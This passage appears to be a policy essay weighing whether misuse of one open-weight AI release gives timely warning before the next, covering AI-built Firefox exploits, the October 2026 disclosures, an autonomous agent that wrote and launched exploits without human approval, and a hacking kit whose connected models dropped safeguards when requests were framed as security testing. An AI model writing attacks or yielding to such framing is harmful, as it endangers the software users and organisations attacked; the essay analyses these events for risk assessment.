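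People could have learned of this danger earlier from a closed model. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It finished the first within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before the Firefox release containing that fix, according to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* (2026). Anthropic's report came about eleven weeks before GLM-5.3's weights were released and twenty weeks before Epoch's report. In Epoch's tests, GLM-5.3 still succeeded against every Firefox release from 17 September to 26 October, so the early warning had not solved the problem.

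### The October disclosures

Five major security incidents became public between 16 and 23 October, and some security specialists began calling the month "Black October". The most serious was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, which runs on around 70% of websites. The others were a flaw in Google's Brotli compression software, a set of flaws in Plex media servers, a flaw of the highest possible severity in the code-hosting software GitLab, and eight compromised keys at eMudhra, a company that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

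The rise in disclosures could have come from attackers starting to use GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for about seven weeks, or from defenders finding more flaws, as happened with PHP2Shell. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that two groups of defenders discovered the PHP2Shell flaws. Calif used OpenAI's frontier models, and Wiz, which belongs to Google, used in-house models. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody had been able to make one work.

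Plex had fixed its flaws in early August, more than two months before they attracted wide attention. Nobody has confirmed any malicious use of eMudhra's keys. A count of that week's disclosures therefore mixes old flaws with new ones, and defenders' discoveries with attacks.

Some attackers exploited PHP2Shell. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the official disclosure. Attempts reached the tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the disclosure and the hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to Cloudflare figures in CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026).

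These numbers greatly overstate the damage, because an exploit built for one PHP server rarely works on another without changes. Wiz had not seen a PHP2Shell attack succeed from start to finish in its own monitoring. The best-documented success was a campaign that took full control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The security company Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's infrastructure but had no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

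Attackers who use AI may not be using an open-weight model, and even the term "open-source AI" can refer to the software that directs a model rather than the model itself. The table separates the main cases.

| Event | Known role of AI | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July | AI carried out the attack | Closed OpenAI models |
| Attack on Taiwan's government, reported in August | Open-source AI agents took part | Not identified |
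| Discovery of PHP2Shell | Defenders used AI to find the flaws | OpenAI's frontier models and Wiz's in-house models |
| Firewall break-ins through PHP2Shell | Signs of AI-assisted tools | Not identified |
| Epoch's Firefox exploits | Researchers tested what AI could do | Open-weight GLM-5.3 |

Of these five, only Epoch's study clearly involved an open-weight model, and the study harmed nobody. The attack most clearly linked to particular models used closed ones. The events of October are therefore poor evidence either that GLM-5.3 had caused a wave of attacks or that it had caused none.

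### Attacks without a human operator

Google's threat researchers give a better view of misuse over time because they have reported on the same question repeatedly. In March 2026 Google's incident-response unit, Mandiant, did not consider 2025 a year in which AI had directly caused breaches. In September Google had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Ten weeks later it had observed one, called exploit_agent, which studied newly released fixes, wrote attacks and launched them without human approval, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

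This progression supports the view that misuse develops in visible stages, but the September report also shows how quickly reassurance can go out of date. A developer relying on that reassurance could have published about two more models, at the usual pace, before Google corrected it.

The November finding is hard to connect with any one release. The operator of exploit_agent had linked it to several frontier models and several local ones. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that the local models ran on the operator's own computers. Those were almost certainly open-weight, since the operator would otherwise have had to steal the weights or train a model. Nobody can say whether the attacks needed the open-weight models without knowing which model wrote a successful exploit.

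The FBI alert concerned ARTEX, a free hacking kit that appeared online in July and that attackers had used since at least August. In one campaign they stole personal information about some 67,000 people from financial institutions in South Korea. In another they used a cloud backup service to reach more than 2,250 customer accounts.

ARTEX contains no AI model of its own, so attackers connect it to one they choose. The FBI found that low-cost Chinese models were the most common choice, partly because they showed no safeguards once a request was presented as security testing. Many Chinese models are open-weight, but their developers also sell cheap access through hosted services. An attacker who used such a service may have gained nothing from the publication of the weights.

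Even the total number of attacks is hard to interpret. In August, Google counted 22 attacks on flaws that the software's maker did not yet know about (zero-day exploits), compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. GLM-5.3's full weights were public for only the last few days of August, so they can't explain much of that rise.

Google also learned a good deal because attackers were careless. It found exploit_agent on a server that the operator had left open to the internet, and an exposed server had also revealed an earlier system holding more than 23,800 stolen passwords and other secrets. More careful operators may have been doing the same things unnoticed.

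### Lambert's claim and his revision

The clearest argument that the alarm was excessive is Lambert's claim that an open-weight Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine. He based this on his judgement that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of capability without much visible effect. He expected an open Mythos to cause more security incidents, but thought this would look "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

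He set this against what he called a falsifiable prediction by the people most worried about open weights, that the current open models would do substantial and unprecedented harm by crippling computer infrastructure. After criticism that nobody had predicted a true disaster, he collected examples from April:

- Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said of Mythos Preview that if criminals or hostile states got hold of it, "it would be an actual disaster".
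- Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".
- Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, predicted "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits for essentially all the software on Earth" and added, "It would be chaos."

Lambert considers the third more reasonable than the others, and says the chaos has so far affected only people who run large digital products. Some of the three predictions are easier to refute than others. Wiblin's is definite, though it concerns a leak in April, before defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. Anthropic said only that the consequences could be severe, which a month without serious harm can hardly disprove. None of the three quotations includes a date by which the harm should appear or a threshold for how much harm would confirm the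 prediction.

On 30 October, after the wave of disclosures, Lambert partly revised his claim. He wrote that he should have said what he meant by "fine" and given more credit to those who had described a new period of instability. He now expected software companies to face an expensive and difficult change in how they work. He remained fairly optimistic because he thought people were good at muddling through such problems.

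He also argued that a working exploit is only one step in an attack. To use Epoch's Firefox exploit, a criminal would have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. This is a fair reason to expect fewer victims than test results alone would suggest, but a weaker one for thinking the number will stay low, because criminals already know how to lure people to websites.

A period with little reported misuse of open models could also mean that attackers had better options. Google describes criminals breaking into companies' cloud accounts to use AI at the victims' expense, sometimes running up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Someone with stolen access to a leading closed model has little need to set up a slightly weaker open one. The advantage of stolen access may disappear as developers of closed models restrict them more tightly and open models improve.

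### What a quiet month is worth

A short calculation shows how much a month without visible harm should reassure a developer. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its latest open model is dangerous. Suppose also that a dangerous model would cause visible harm at an average rate, or *hazard*, of 0.2 a month, while a safe one would cause none.

A dangerous model then has an e^(−0.2) chance, or 82%, of getting through its first month without visible harm. A quiet month is therefore only slightly more likely with a safe model than with a dangerous one. In general, if *p* is the initial chance of danger, *h* the monthly hazard and *t* the number of quiet months, Bayes' rule gives

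chance of danger = *p*e^(−*ht*) / (*p*e^(−*ht*) + 1 − *p*)

| Hazard of visible harm | After 1 quiet month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a month | 45% | 35% | 23% | 8% |
| 0.1 a month | 48% | 43% | 35% | 23% |
| 0.02 a month | 49.5% | 48.5% | 47% | 44% |

With a hazard of 0.2 a month, the month or so of quiet that Lambert relied on should lower a 50% belief in danger only to about 45%. To get that belief below 10% before publishing anything stronger, the developer would have to wait 11 months. At one open release every five weeks, about nine other models would come out in that time.

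The second row also applies to a model whose misuse causes 0.2 harmful incidents a month, if investigators notice only half of the incidents and trace those to the model. A month with no reported incidents is weaker evidence that misuse is rare when attackers are better at hiding it.

Harm also takes time to become public. Attackers had been using ARTEX for at least ten weeks before the FBI's public alert. If every case took three months to become public, a lack of reports in the first three months after a release would provide no reassurance. The developer's belief would still be 50% after three months and would fall to 35% only after six months without reports.

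These figures assume that visible harm comes only from the dangerous model. Serious attacks also happen without it, so a month with attacks can be hard to interpret too. Suppose there would be 0.8 serious attacks a month without the model and 1 with it. A month with at least one attack is then only slightly more likely if the model is dangerous, and should raise the developer's belief that it is dangerous from 50% to 53%. October was such a month. Many things went wrong, but so little was known about which models attackers had used that neither Lambert nor his critics should have changed their minds very much. A single attack traced to GLM-5.3's weights would have been much stronger evidence.

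### Harm that may not start small

Misuse of one release can inform decisions about the next only if minor harm usually precedes major harm. It often does in hacking, where attackers make huge numbers of attempts and victims can detect many of the failures. Google notes that current AI attack systems leave recognisable traces because they "trade stealth for velocity".

Biological misuse may give much less warning. A failed attempt to grow a dangerous virus may harm nobody and leave no public evidence, and most of the work happens in private before there is a virus to release, so the first incident outsiders can see may be an outbreak. An early success could also be the worst one, since a virus that spreads between people can cause far more harm than its maker could cause directly.

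A long quiet period is then almost no evidence that the risk is low. One estimate discussed earlier put the added chance of a severe pandemic from unsafeguarded open models at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. If a developer gave a 50% chance that its model carried an added risk of 0.1% a year, a year without such a pandemic would lower that belief by 0.025 percentage points. By the earlier calculation, that risk would still amount to 30,000 expected deaths a year.

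There could still be earlier signs, but somebody has to look for them. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders and report suspicious ones, and police may arrest people while they are still planning an attack. Evidence that a model had helped in one of these cases would be valuable even if the plan had no chance of working.

A catastrophic cyberattack can also come without smaller ones before it. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* argues that markets have kept losses from everyday attacks manageable but are bad at pricing rare disasters. Lloyd's of London, for example, does not insure against severe state-backed cyberattacks. Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing the hacking ability of advanced models, discusses in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* how states could retrain open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful cyber weapons. A state that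 did so would have good reason to keep the weapon secret until it was needed.

Saxe also discusses why the "cyber Pearl Harbor" that people have predicted since the early 2000s never came. Two decades without one are evidence that such attacks are harder or less attractive than the forecasts assumed. But attackers couldn't use AI agents for nearly all of that time, so it is weaker evidence about the risk now.

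A clear warning about a rare disaster may not lead to action, either. In 2019 a report from a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory virus that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only $1 to $2 per person a year. Governments had largely failed to prepare when COVID-19 arrived. If they ignore such forecasts and wait for small incidents that never come, a release-by-release policy will give them no usable warning of biological misuse.

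### What people can still change after release

Once a model's weights are public, the most useful response to a warning is often to repair what the model can attack. Mozilla repaired Firefox after Epoch reported a flaw in it. Epoch recommends that software makers shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, and that they avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine them.

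This would help against much of the current threat. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, says attackers mostly go after "known, unfixed issues", according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. But there is little time to fix them. In late August, researchers used AI to build working attacks on office printing software within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after disclosure, an attacker was attacking hundreds of organisations. India's cyber-security agency asks organisations to fix flaws on internet-facing systems within 12 hours, where feasible, if attackers are already exploiting them.

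Some machines will never get a fix. In October, cyberattacks disabled refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Danfoss, which makes the controllers, said it had stopped issuing updates for most of the affected models because of their age. Owners of those controllers have to replace them or disconnect them from the internet. PHP's developers published minimal fixes for several unsupported versions because PHP2Shell was so serious, but people still had to install them.

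Withdrawing a tool after misuse does much less. ARTEX's developer took it down on 8 October, but copies, modified versions and a paid edition continued to circulate. In early November, researchers counted more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet. Published weights would also continue to circulate after their developer withdrew them.

A warning can also change later releases, including those of other companies. Anthropic's and Epoch's results were public before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in early November. Its developer could have repeated the Firefox test and delayed the weights if the model did as well as GLM-5.3. A longer delay would also give software makers more time to release fixes. In Anthropic's June study, Mythos Preview finished its exploit 18 days before the Firefox release containing the first fix, so a two-week hold like Z.ai's, starting then, would have ended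 four days before that release.

In biology, governments can still strengthen the defences Toner lists, such as DNA screening, after a dangerous release. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses. Most take much longer to put in place than a browser update, so they depend more on warnings before the weights are released.

### What incident data would settle the dispute

Public reports rarely contain enough detail to decide whether harm after one release gives warning in time for the next release. A better record would say when each attack happened, when investigators discovered it and when they made it public. It would name the model and version, say whether the attacker used a hosted service or downloaded weights, and state how sure the investigators were. They would also need to judge whether the attacker could have done the same with an older model or without AI.

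Failed attacks belong in the record too, because they show whether small incidents come before large ones. The record should also include cases where investigators checked for AI use and found none. Without these, a rise in AI-related cases might only mean that more investigators had started checking.

Victims and incident responders hold most of the information about misuse and often have reasons to keep it private. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) suggests that Congress could set up incident reporting for AI. He is responding to failures in laboratories' own testing, so a system for reporting misuse would have to cover more organisations. Investigators would learn about privately run copies of open models mainly from seized or exposed computers.

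Such a record would take time to become useful. If a dangerous model caused visible harm once every five months on average, it would have a one-in-twenty chance of causing none in 15 months. Investigators could learn faster by pooling the records of similar models. Five models watched for three months each provide as much evidence as one watched for 15, if they are about equally dangerous and attackers use them independently.

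With enough cases, researchers could compare the time it usually takes to trace an attack to an open model with the time until a more capable open model appears, which averaged about twelve weeks in Epoch's series. If investigators usually traced attacks within a month, supporters of frequent releases would have good evidence that misuse of one model can give warning before a more capable one is released. If tracing usually took six months, two models more capable than the one used in the attack would already be public by then.
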